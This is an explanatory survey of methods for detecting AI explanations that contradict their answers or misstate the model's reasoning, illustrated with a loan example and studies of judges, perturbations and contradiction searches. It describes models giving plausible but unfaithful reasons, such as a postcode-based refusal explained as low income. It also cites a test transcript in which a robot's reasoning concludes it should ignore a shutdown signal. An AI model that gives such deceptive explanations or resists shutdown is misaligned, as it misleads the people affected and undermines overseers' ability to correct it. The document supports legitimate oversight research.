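# Detecting inconsistent or logically flawed explanations produced by machine learning models

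## What it means for an explanation to contradict its prediction

Machine learning models score credit applications, read medical scans and answer questions, and many give a reason with the result. In this field, an explanation is anything a system offers as the reason for a prediction, whether it comes from the model itself or from separate software that analyses the model afterwards. People use explanations to decide whether to rely on a prediction, to find errors and to contest decisions, so a wrong explanation can do harm. Many wrong explanations are hard to catch. Some are easier because they conflict with something that can be checked, namely the prediction, another explanation, the model's behaviour when its input changes, or the rules of logic.

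### One loan, three explanations

A hypothetical model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and also has a steady job, a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot), or both. Ruth has all three, so the model approves her loan.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, bases its scores on Shapley values, a formula from game theory. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each feature by the average change in the prediction when it is added. Ruth's three features allow six orders. If a missing feature counts as "no", adding income changes the prediction from refusal to approval in four of them, and adding the job or the guarantor does so in one each. The scores are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the job and the guarantor, and they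 add up to 1, the full change from refusal to approval.

A rule gives conditions and a result, such as "if income is high and the job is steady, approve." *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) explained loan decisions to users with SHAP scores and with rules from Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model gives the same prediction with high probability. In the toy model, the rule about income and job holds without exception, so these features form a sufficient set, meaning that holding them at their values guarantees the prediction whatever the other features do. For some real models, a logic solver can prove such a guarantee. A sufficient set is called an abductive explanation if removing any feature would lose the guarantee, as it would here. Ruth's case has two abductive explanations: income and job, and income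 and guarantor.

Before giving its answer, a language model might write reasoning such as "Income is high. The job is steady, so the second requirement holds too. Approve." This is called a chain of thought. Models can also write their explanation after the answer, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts systems by this order. The order matters because text written after an answer cannot have produced it, while a chain of thought might have.

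Sun also notes that scores for single words don't capture how words act together. Similarly, Ruth's two scores of 1/6 don't show that the job and the guarantor can replace each other. A pair of rules or a sentence of prose can show this.

### Four kinds of conflict

**The explanation supports a different answer.** Suppose the model writes that Ruth has neither a steady job nor a guarantor, so her application fails, and then outputs "approve". *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Hedging, trying several directions before settling on one, and giving a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question do not count as inconsistencies. Other forms of explanation can fail in the same way. Attribution scores can add up to a refusal, or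 a rule can yield "refuse" on Ruth's data, even though the model outputs "approve".

When a model's explanation contradicts its prediction, the prediction isn't necessarily wrong. *CORA* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found this conflict across models and visual tasks. Where it occurred, the final answer was correct more often than the answer the reasoning implied.

Two explanations contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same case, as with "Ruth has a steady job" and "Ruth has no steady job" in one loan application. Explanations can also differ without contradicting each other. "Approved because of income and job" and "approved because of income and guarantor" are different explanations of Ruth's loan, and both are right.

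*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of searching for pairs of inconsistent explanations. It defines two explanations as inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the instances and predictions they explain. In its example, a model answers two questions about the same picture. It answers yes to whether there is an animal, "because there is a dog in the image", and no to whether a Husky is visible, "because there is no dog in the image". These explanations contradict each other only because they are about the same picture. Only statements of general knowledge contradict each other regardless of the input, as when one explanation counts women as people and another denies it.

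Camburu and colleagues also warn that both explanations may be faithful, meaning that both accurately describe what happened inside the model. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. A contradictory pair therefore shows that at least one explanation is unfaithful or that the model made a mistake on at least one input, but the pair alone isn't enough to determine which.

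Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that the feature attribution methods SHAP and LIME rest on different assumptions and can disagree even if each is faithful. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, in 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets, tree-based and linear models gave systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical.

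An explanation method may give different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Whether this is a fault depends on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this assumption in much of the literature but does not endorse it. If the assumption holds, the different explanations prove that the method is unfaithful. But if a bank's high-income applicants all happen to have steady jobs, a model that looks only at income and a model that checks both income and employment would agree on every application for different reasons, so their explanations should differ.

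A model's behaviour can contradict its explanation even when the text of the explanation shows no error. Suppose the model approves Ruth's application, and the model's explanation is that it would have refused her without her steady job. A checker submits the application again with the job removed, and the model still approves it because she has a guarantor.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on seven language models, using small tables of data on incomes, house prices and heart disease. They asked each model to edit an input so that the model's own prediction would flip, then gave it the edited input in a fresh conversation so that its earlier answer could not influence the new one. On the income data, the edits flipped the prediction 97% of the time on average when the models could make any edit they liked, but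 36% of the time when they were asked for the smallest edit that would work.

A checker has to be careful about what the explanation asserts. Ruth's job has a positive score of 1/6, yet removing the job alone does not change the prediction. The score is still correct because it averages over cases in which the guarantor is missing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes further complications with language models. The same input can give different outputs on different runs, a stray comma can change a prediction, and a model may rely on stored knowledge when words are removed from the input, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

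**A step does not follow.** The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if the premises are also true. Its example of a valid but unsound argument starts from two false premises, that every toaster is golden and that anything golden can travel through time, and concludes that every toaster is a time machine. A flaw is harder to notice when every sentence is true but the argument is invalid, as in "Every approved applicant has a high income. Ruth has a high income. Therefore the model approves Ruth." The conclusion does not follow because an applicant with a high income but neither a job nor a guarantor would fit both premises and be refused.

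Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, cross the two questions. Here are their four labels applied to Ruth, taking the bank's approval rule as given:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: "High income, steady job, so approve." | Non-entailment: "High income, steady job, so refuse." |
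| At least one premise false | Confabulation: "Low income, so refuse." | Hallucination: "Low income, steady job, so approve." |

Researchers have produced flawed explanations on purpose by pushing a model's internal activations towards the wrong answer while it wrote. One explanation included the false premise "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and the wrong answer followed logically from it, so a check of the logic alone would not catch the error. When the last step of an explanation does not entail the model's answer, the explanation may support a different answer, but a faulty step can also occur in the middle of an explanation that still reaches the model's answer.

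### Consistent, valid, faithful, plausible

An explanation can be consistent, valid, plausible or faithful, and it can have one of these properties without another. A consistent explanation does not contradict whatever it is being compared with, which may be the prediction, another explanation or the model's behaviour. A valid explanation is one whose steps follow logically. In Jacovi and Goldberg's standard definitions, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

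Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of an explanation that fits the model's answer but not the computation that produced it. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the company's model Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude's explanation uses valid arithmetic and leads to its answer, 95, so a reader would probably accept it.

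For the opposite case, suppose the bank's model has learned to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. The explanation "Refused because of the postcode" would be faithful, though most applicants would find it outrageous. If an applicant's income is in fact low, "Refused because of low income" would be plausible and consistent with the refusal, but unfaithful. An explanation can even be faithful and invalid, if the model infers approval from high income alone and the explanation reports that inference.

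Researchers use "faithfulness" in more than one sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on hallucination often uses it to mean agreement between a model's output and the user's input. This is different from whether an explanation reports what produced the prediction.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as deleting the words an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that tests which compare only outputs measure self-consistency, which is necessary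 for faithfulness but not sufficient. They consider a pass provisional, because it may only mean that nobody has yet tried the edit that exposes the conflict. They also ran the existing tests on the same models and data. For Llama 2 7B on one set of logic puzzles, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 2% under one test to about two thirds under another, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

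Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because every explanation simplifies the model, a critic can always find a counterexample. They would therefore rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful.

### Perturbations

Most tests that go beyond reading the explanation use a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the input, the explanation or the model to see the effect. Removing Ruth's guarantor changes the input, inserting a false step into the chain of thought changes the explanation, and shifting its activations, as Cox and colleagues did, changes the model. The flip rate is the share of perturbed cases in which the model's answer changes.

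Perturbation size is how large the change is under a stated measure. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which for three yes-or-no features is the share of features that change. Making Ruth's income low is a change of 1/3 and flips the decision. Removing both job and guarantor also flips it, but is a change of 2/3, so an explanation that names this change is true but overshoots the smallest sufficient change by 1/3. When free to choose any edit, OpenAI's model o3 always found one that worked, but overshot by an average of 0.16 on the income data and 0.50 on heart disease. The size of the overshoot depends heavily on the measure. For Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, it averaged 0.14 by Gower's distance and 0.58 by a measure of similarity in meaning.

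Perturbation type is the kind of change made to an explanation, such as a paraphrase, a deletion, a false step or a swapped fact. Replacing "steady" with "permanent" or "temporary" changes one word either way, but only "temporary" should affect the loan decision. Type can matter even when the perturbation replaces the whole explanation. When Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half the answers flipped for every model on a task about spotting anachronisms.

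### Two senses of "known", and two error rates

Testing a detector requires explanations with known flaws. Evaluators can plant flaws themselves, so they know that each flaw is present and usually where it is. Someone must find and label natural flaws, which the model produces unprompted.

"Known" can also mean that the detector was exposed to a perturbation type during development or training. Such a type is called seen, and any other type is unseen. This sense is independent of the first. An evaluator can plant a swapped fact in Ruth's file and know where it is, even if deleted steps are the only type the detector has seen. A flaw that nobody planted may also belong to a seen type.

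The detection rate (or recall) is the share of flawed explanations that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound explanations that it wrongly flags. Neither is much use alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan explanations are flawed, and a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 flawed explanations and 95 sound ones, so most of its alarms are false.

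An average over flaw types can also hide failure on one type. Santano used a language model to judge another model's explanations in 60 transcripts, many with planted flaws. The judge's overall recall was 0.71, but it correctly labelled none of the transcripts whose reasoning supported incompatible conclusions.

### What a checker can reach

Some checkers have only the text of the input, the explanation and the answer, perhaps months after the model produced them. They can compare the reasoning with the answer, check its steps, and compare two explanations if both are in the file, but they cannot test the model's behaviour. Santano gives this as the practical reason for studying consistency, since tests of faithfulness need experiments that nobody can run on an old transcript.

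A checker who can send the model new inputs can remove Ruth's job from the input and see whether the prediction changes. A checker who can also read or alter the model's internals can look for the computation that the explanation describes, as Anthropic did with the sum.

The usual labels for access to a model are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define grey-box differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a limited view of internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to internals. "Text only", "repeated queries" and "internals" are plainer terms.

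The text of an explanation may be incomplete. When Santano collected transcripts through the providers' interfaces, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its default settings, returned none. When a summary contradicts an answer, the contradiction may come from the model's reasoning or only from the summary.

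## Comparing an explanation with the answer it comes with

The simplest checks need only one input, one answer and one explanation, and test whether the explanation supports that answer rather than another. A checker can do this by asking a reader directly, by hiding the answer and seeing whether a reader can work it out, or by calculating how much the explanation raises the odds of the answer.

### Asking a judge whether the answer follows

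The usual reader is another language model, the judge. Santano gives the judge a list of checks to apply in order, and the first one that fits decides the label. Here is the list, with examples from Ruth's loan:

| Check, in order | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is missing | Not applicable | Reasoning with no decision after it |
| The reasoning does not engage with the question | Absent reasoning | "The task is to assess a loan application." |
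| The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | Contradictory reasoning | "Her income means we must approve. Her income means we must refuse." |
| The reasoning is incoherent but has no outright contradiction | Apparent confusion | "Jobs vary. A guarantor is one thing, and income another." |
| The conclusion points one way and the answer goes another | Reasoning reversal | "High income, steady job, so approve." Answer: "Refused." |
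| The reasoning raises specific points that the answer ignores | Reasoning abandonment | "Approve, but warn her that the rate may rise." Answer: "Approved." |
| The reasoning is too thin to have produced this answer | Perfunctory reasoning | "Her finances look fine." Answer: a detailed six-year repayment plan |
| None of the above | Consistent | "High income, steady job, so approve." Answer: "Approved." |

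Santano fixed the order so that the judge would not default to a familiar label, such as reversal, when a rarer one fits better. The boundaries between labels are still unclear. One of Santano's examples of perfunctory reasoning is a single sentence in which the model restates its role from the task, but under the list's definitions a restatement counts as absent reasoning.

Santano made the flawed test transcripts by editing real ones. In one, a warehouse robot's reasoning concludes that it should ignore a shutdown signal, and Santano replaced the robot's answer with one that accepts the shutdown. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, precision (the share of flagged explanations that really are flawed) was 0.96. The judge found 75% of reversals, 62% of abandonments and half of the confused transcripts, but none of the contradictory ones. Each of these figures is based on a handful of transcripts,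 and Santano alone supplied the labels. Results also varied widely between judges. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall (the share of flawed explanations that were flagged) of 0.63, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a recall of only 0.39.

Santano then ran the judge on unedited transcripts from three models. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 10% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation, the rate reached 26% for Gemini on one set. But most flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning, not reasoning that contradicted the answer. One flagged DeepSeek transcript contained no reasoning. Gemini's transcripts contained only summaries, which leave out detail, so the 26% may reflect what Google chose to return more than how the model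 reasoned.

Judging is easier when the question is narrower, such as whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which trains models to reason about audio, has its judge flag a response only if the conclusion of the reasoning disagrees with the answer or the reasoning breaks off early, regardless of whether the answer is correct. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the judge write down the result that the reasoning reached and compare it with the final answer. In one of their examples, a model measures a line against a picture of a ruler, concludes that it is about 5 cm long, and gives 4 as its answer. When they checked 100 judgments by hand, precision was above 90% and recall was above 85%.

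Santano's judge also did worst where it had to decide how coherent a text was, although the two sets of transcripts are too different for a strict comparison. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), GPT-5.6 rated how closely a model's English reasoning matched its Chinese reasoning on the same question. It chose the same rating as the majority of human annotators 42% of the time and was within one step of their rating 96% of the time. From these results, judges seem more dependable at noticing that two numbers differ than at grading arguments.

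Jia and colleagues also used their judge to count correct answers that came with reasoning for a different answer. A model called Vision-G1 answered 53.9% of questions correctly, averaged over five benchmarks of reasoning about images. Excluding answers that conflicted with the reasoning lowered this to 48.4%. Training can widen this gap. When Jia and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only correct final answers, it scored 53.8%, or 47.1% with conflicting answers excluded. This makes sense, because that reward does not depend on whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. When they also rewarded reasoning steps that recur in successful solutions, the scores were 55.3% and 53.2%.

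### Hiding the answer and deriving it again

A judge that can see the answer may read the reasoning charitably. An alternative is to remove the answer and ask the judge which answer the remaining text supports.

*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with final answers in about 65,000 responses, which six models wrote in six languages to multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts. The researchers translated everything into English, removed the final answer, and had Meta's Llama 4 Scout pick the option that the remaining text supported. For responses written in English, Scout's pick differed from the original model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the model. For Korean, the range was 8.5% to 13.3%. Mismatches were more common when the original model's answer was wrong. In Korean, they occurred in 18% to 28% of responses with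 wrong answers and 6% to 9% of those with right answers.

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that languages in non-Latin scripts have about twice as many mismatches as those in Latin scripts. Script alone can't explain this, because Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, had rates close to those of Spanish. Translation may account for some of the Korean mismatches. The translation check they describe covered 30 Spanish examples and no Korean ones.

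The judge's accuracy is a bigger worry. On 24 cases where two human annotators agreed on the option, the judge chose the same one 15 times. A judge this inaccurate cannot establish that 2% or 3% of explanations conflict with their answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning rules out option A, because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and supports option D, but the judge recorded A. The count also omits cases where the judge found that the reasoning supported no option, although the reasoning fails to support the answer in those cases too.

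Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, have a model finish the reasoning instead of just reading it. They call an explanation forward consistent if this leads back to the original answer. Their explanations are accounts of how a school student might have reached a wrong answer in mathematics, not a model's reasons for its own prediction, but the procedure would be the same:

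1. Take a problem, the student's wrong answer, and reasoning that is supposed to lead to it.
2. Remove the final answer from the reasoning.
3. Tell a model that it is the student and must continue its own work without correcting any mistakes.
4. Compare the new answer with the student's.

In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3, and has 12 left. The package held 10, but the student answered 4. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write reasoning that would lead to 4, it correctly worked out 10 and then subtracted 6 without a good reason. Whether a checker detects this flaw can depend on where the explanation is cut. A checker that continues the work should answer 10 if the cut removes the subtraction, and that answer won't match the 4, but when the subtraction is left in, the checker only has to copy the 4.

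The result also depends on the checker, and a more capable one isn't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the student's wrong answer in only 21.6% of cases. In 70.4% it gave the correct answer, despite being told to preserve mistakes. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b recovered the student's answer about half the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained for this task recovered it in 70.2% of cases and corrected the mistake in only 4.6%.

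A checker that solves the problem on its own raises a false alarm whenever an explanation leads to a wrong answer. It can also miss flaws in explanations of correct answers, since it may reach the right answer even if the reasoning doesn't support it. This could partly explain why Ovalle and colleagues found fewer mismatches among correct answers.

Ikram and colleagues used their trained checker on 26,584 newly generated explanations of student mistakes. A separate judge gave 67.3% of them the top score for realism, but the checker could recover the intended answer from only 42.9%. An explanation can apparently sound realistic without containing enough information to produce its answer. The true gap is probably smaller, because the checker also failed on about 30% of the student reasoning in its original test.

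### Measuring how far the explanation favours the answer

Some explanations fit either answer. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 points to a hotel review's positive language both to explain why the review is genuine and to explain why it is fake. A judge who sees only one of these explanations might accept it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) suggests that this is common. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, the reasoning behind them was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Similar wording is a reason to test whether an explanation favours its answer at all, but it does not prove that the explanation supports both answers equally, because one "not" can reverse an argument.

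Zhao and Daumé's measure, prediction-explanation consistency, compares how likely the model is to write the explanation under each answer:

C(e) = log [ P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, not a) ]

Here q is the question, a is the model's answer, e is the explanation, and P is a probability assigned by the model. A positive score means the explanation is more likely under the given answer than under the opposite one. A score near zero means the explanation is about equally likely under either answer.

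The probability of a whole passage is hard to estimate and depends on the passage's length. Zhao and Daumé therefore use Bayes' rule to turn the comparison around:

C(e) = log [ P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(not a | q) ]

The first term is the log-odds of the answer after the model has read the explanation, and the second is the log-odds before. Suppose the bank's model gives approval of Ruth's loan a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. After the explanation "she has a high income and a steady job", the probability rises to 95%, or 19 to 1. With natural logarithms, the score is log(19/4), or about 1.56, which means the explanation is 4.75 times as likely under approval as under refusal.

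Now suppose the explanation is "she asked for a large loan", and the probability of approval falls to 60%. The score is log(1.5/4), or about −0.98. The model still favours approval, so a test that hid the answer would recover it, but the negative score means the explanation counts against the decision it is supposed to justify.

Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent if it scores above 2. A score of 2 means the explanation is about 7.4 times as likely under the given answer as under the alternative. They tested three models on telling genuine hotel and product reviews from fake ones, and 61.7% of Yi 1.5's explanations, 75.4% of Llama 2's and 85.6% of Mistral's scored below 0.

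These shares don't mean that most explanations argued for the opposite answer, because the score measures a change in confidence, and a model that starts out very confident has little room to become more confident. If its probability for an answer falls from 99.9% to 99% after it reads an explanation, the score is about −2.3, even though the model remains almost certain. Zhao and Daumé first trained the models to perform well on this task, so high starting confidence is likely. The scores also change with the wording of the prompt. The rank correlations between pairs of prompts had confidence intervals ranging from 0.21 to 0.60, where 1 would mean that both prompts put the explanations in the same order. That may be good enough for comparing models, but it is weak support for judging a single explanation.

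Some evidence suggests that the score tracks something useful. Zhao and Daumé trained the models to write explanations that score higher, then used these explanations to teach other models to predict the original models' answers. Their predictions were 1.5 to 9.7 points better than those of models taught with the earlier explanations.

Zhao and Daumé argue that an inconsistent explanation must also be unfaithful, because a faithful one cannot support both an answer and its opposite. This may not hold when a model bases its answer on a bad reason and reports that reason accurately. The score partly avoids this problem by using the model's own probabilities, so a reason that makes the answer more probable counts as support even if a person would find it absurd. Computing the score therefore requires access to those probabilities, which a stored transcript rarely includes.

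### Checking the claims in the explanation

The methods described so far mostly do not check the factual claims in an explanation, so they can miss a false premise such as "Ruth has a low income." Catching it requires a record of the facts.

*AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations from models that inspect photographs of manufactured products for defects. The datasets record whether each product is defective, what kind of defect it has, and where. A small language model reads only the explanation and extracts its claims on these points, choosing from fixed lists of options, such as nine regions of the image for the location. A simple rule then compares the claims with the record.

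The rule gives a truth score and a completeness score. The truth score, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, measures whether the stated claims are true, not whether they reflect how the model decided. The completeness score measures how much of the record the explanation covers. Without it, a model could score well by being vague. Suppose a hazelnut has a crack at the top left, and the explanation is "Yes, there is a cut at the top left." The verdict and location are right but the type is wrong, so the explanation scores 0.5 for truth and 0.75 for completeness. "Yes, there is a defect" scores 1 for truth, because nothing in it is false, but 0.5 for completeness.

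Such a check works only if the extractor responds to what an explanation claims and not to how it is worded. Wang and colleagues rewrote 150 explanations in four ways and measured how often the extractor responded correctly. They also tested a version that had not trained on rewritten explanations:

| Rewrite | Correct response | Full training | No rewrites in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same claims as before | 92.7% | 85.3% |
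| Different defect type | The new type | 100% | 88.0% |
| Different location | The new location | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Generic "yes, there is a defect" | No type or location | 82.7% | 0% |

The training rewrites included paraphrases, swapped defect types and versions with the defect type removed, but no swapped locations. The extractor still handled swapped locations well. It can do badly on other types of change it hasn't seen, as it did with the generic answer when trained without rewrites. Every training explanation that reported a defect then also named its type, so the extractor learned to supply a type even when the text gave none.

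The truth scores ranked explanations much as two human experts did, both of whom co-wrote the paper, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. On a dataset that the extractor had not trained on, the correlation with one expert's ratings was 0.87, partly because more explanations gave a defect's location by naming a part of the object, which the nine regions cannot represent. The check also covers only what the record contains. For example, one of the inspection models often reports how many defects it found, but the scoring rule ignores the number.

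### Coherent explanations of decisions made on other grounds

The bank's model refuses an applicant because of the postcode but gives the applicant's low income as the reason. This explanation could pass every check, because none of them tests whether the postcode influenced the decision. A judge would find that the refusal follows from the explanation, and a checker that couldn't see the answer would also derive "refuse" from it. The consistency score could well be positive, since low income is more likely as an explanation of a refusal than of an approval. The application form confirms that the income is low.

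Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began writing its reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 for nearly every model on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

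These were small models and short questions. An early answer also doesn't make the later explanation false, because the model may have reached that answer for the reasons it then gave. The text would look the same whether or not it had. Santano acknowledges that a transcript can pass as consistent even if the model composed all its reasoning to fit an answer it already had. To find out whether the postcode influenced the refusal, a checker would have to change it and see whether the bank's model still refuses.

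## Looking for contradictions between explanations of different inputs

An explanation can support a model's answer for one input and still contradict the model's explanation for another input. Suppose a bank's model approves one applicant because "a guarantor can replace a steady job" and refuses another because "a guarantor cannot replace a steady job". Each explanation supports its decision, so a checker that looks at one application at a time would accept both. The checker has to compare the two explanations to find that they can't both describe how the bank decides.

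Contradictory pairs of explanations are hard to find by reading. Camburu and colleagues read 50 explanations from one model, then 20 that mentioned women and 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions, but their automated search found hundreds in the same model.

### Searching for a contradictory pair

Camburu and colleagues tested their search on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The search needs a second model that works backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that might lead to that explanation. Here are the steps, with an example from *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023), which later extended the search:

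1. Fix the premise: "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert." Given the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", the model answers that the premise entails it, because "A dirt bike is a motorbike."
2. Write statements that contradict this explanation, such as "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."
3. Give the premise and a contradicting statement to the backwards model, which generates a new hypothesis: "The man is riding a motorbike."
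4. Give the original model the same premise with the new hypothesis. It answers that the premise contradicts the hypothesis, because "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."
5. Check whether the new explanation is on the list from step 2. It is, so the search has found a contradictory pair.

The two hypotheses in this example mean almost the same thing, but in general the new hypothesis can be very different from the old one, as long as it is realistic and the premise stays the same.

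Camburu and colleagues wrote the contradicting statements either by deleting "not" or by swapping one stock phrase for another. The stock phrases are common in human explanations for this task, such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". The bad grammar did little harm, because the backwards model had learned from well-formed hypotheses and mostly produced them.

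The search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test cases. The researchers checked 100 of them and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. One of the unrealistic ones was about a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet on training". That suggests about 443 realistic pairs in total, which they report as a success rate of 4.51%. The search must have missed some contradictions, because step 5 requires an exact match. If the model had written "Dirt bikes aren't motorbikes", for example, the pair would not have counted.

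### A faster search with a knowledge base

Stock phrases differ between datasets, so someone has to collect new ones for each dataset. Jang and colleagues instead used three general rules: add or remove "not", replace an adjective or adverb with its antonym, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. The antonyms and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

These rules can produce false contradictions. For example, ConceptNet lists "man" and "person" as antonyms, and "A dog is not a car" is compatible with "A dog is not a bike". The researchers filtered out such cases, but some doubtful ones remain. Their published examples of contradictions include "a stove heats the room" and "a stove heats the outside", although a stove could do both.

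They measured the search by its success rate and its hit rate. The success rate is the share of test cases for which the search finds at least one contradiction. The hit rate is the share of contradicting statements that the search gets the model to produce. Suppose a search starts from the explanations of 100 loan applications and writes 500 contradicting statements. If the model produces 10 of these, spread over 4 applications, the success rate is 4% and the hit rate is 2%.

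Jang and colleagues ran both searches on WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. They used e-SNLI, the inference dataset from the original study, and Cos-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense:

| Dataset | Search | Time | Success rate | Hits / statements tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 / 24 million |
| e-SNLI | With knowledge base | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 / 88,000 |
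| Cos-E | Original | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 / 5 million |
| Cos-E | With knowledge base | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 / 11,000 |

On e-SNLI, about one statement in 60 from the new search was a hit, compared with about one in 60,000 from the original. The model was the same both times, so the success rate depends heavily on the search. A low rate may mean that the model rarely contradicts itself or that the search is poor at finding contradictions.

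Explanations that people find more convincing aren't necessarily more consistent with each other. On Cos-E, human raters gave WT5-base's explanations an average of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for those of another model, CAGE. But the search for contradictions succeeded more often on WT5-base (0.95%) than on CAGE (0.42%).

Jang and colleagues also tried to repair the models by adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to the input. After they added the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model explained both of its answers with "A dirt bike is a motorbike." Across the models they tested, the repair prevented the search from finding a contradiction in 58% of the cases where it had found one before. But about 20% of the contradictory cases in the repaired models were new. For WT5-base on e-SNLI, the search's success rate fell from 12.88% to 11.45%, which was not statistically significant.

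### Tests on later models

Both searches are now mainly of historical interest, because they targeted small models trained to imitate human explanations. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to questions about images, but again with small models. One model, asked why a woman in a skiing photograph was "wearing goggles", answered that they protect her eyes. When the wording was "using goggles" instead, it answered that she was taking photographs, "because the woman is using a camera".

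Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested much more capable models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model 4,834 pairs of reversed questions rather than searching for a contradictory statement. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

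Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did so. For the first question, it reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and that Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, so the river can't be further south. That reasoning implies "yes" to the reversed question, but the model answered "no" again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models kept the same answer by giving different release dates for the same film.

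The researchers asked each question ten times and flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against this lean. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. Some of these may be chance results, because when the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met these conditions.

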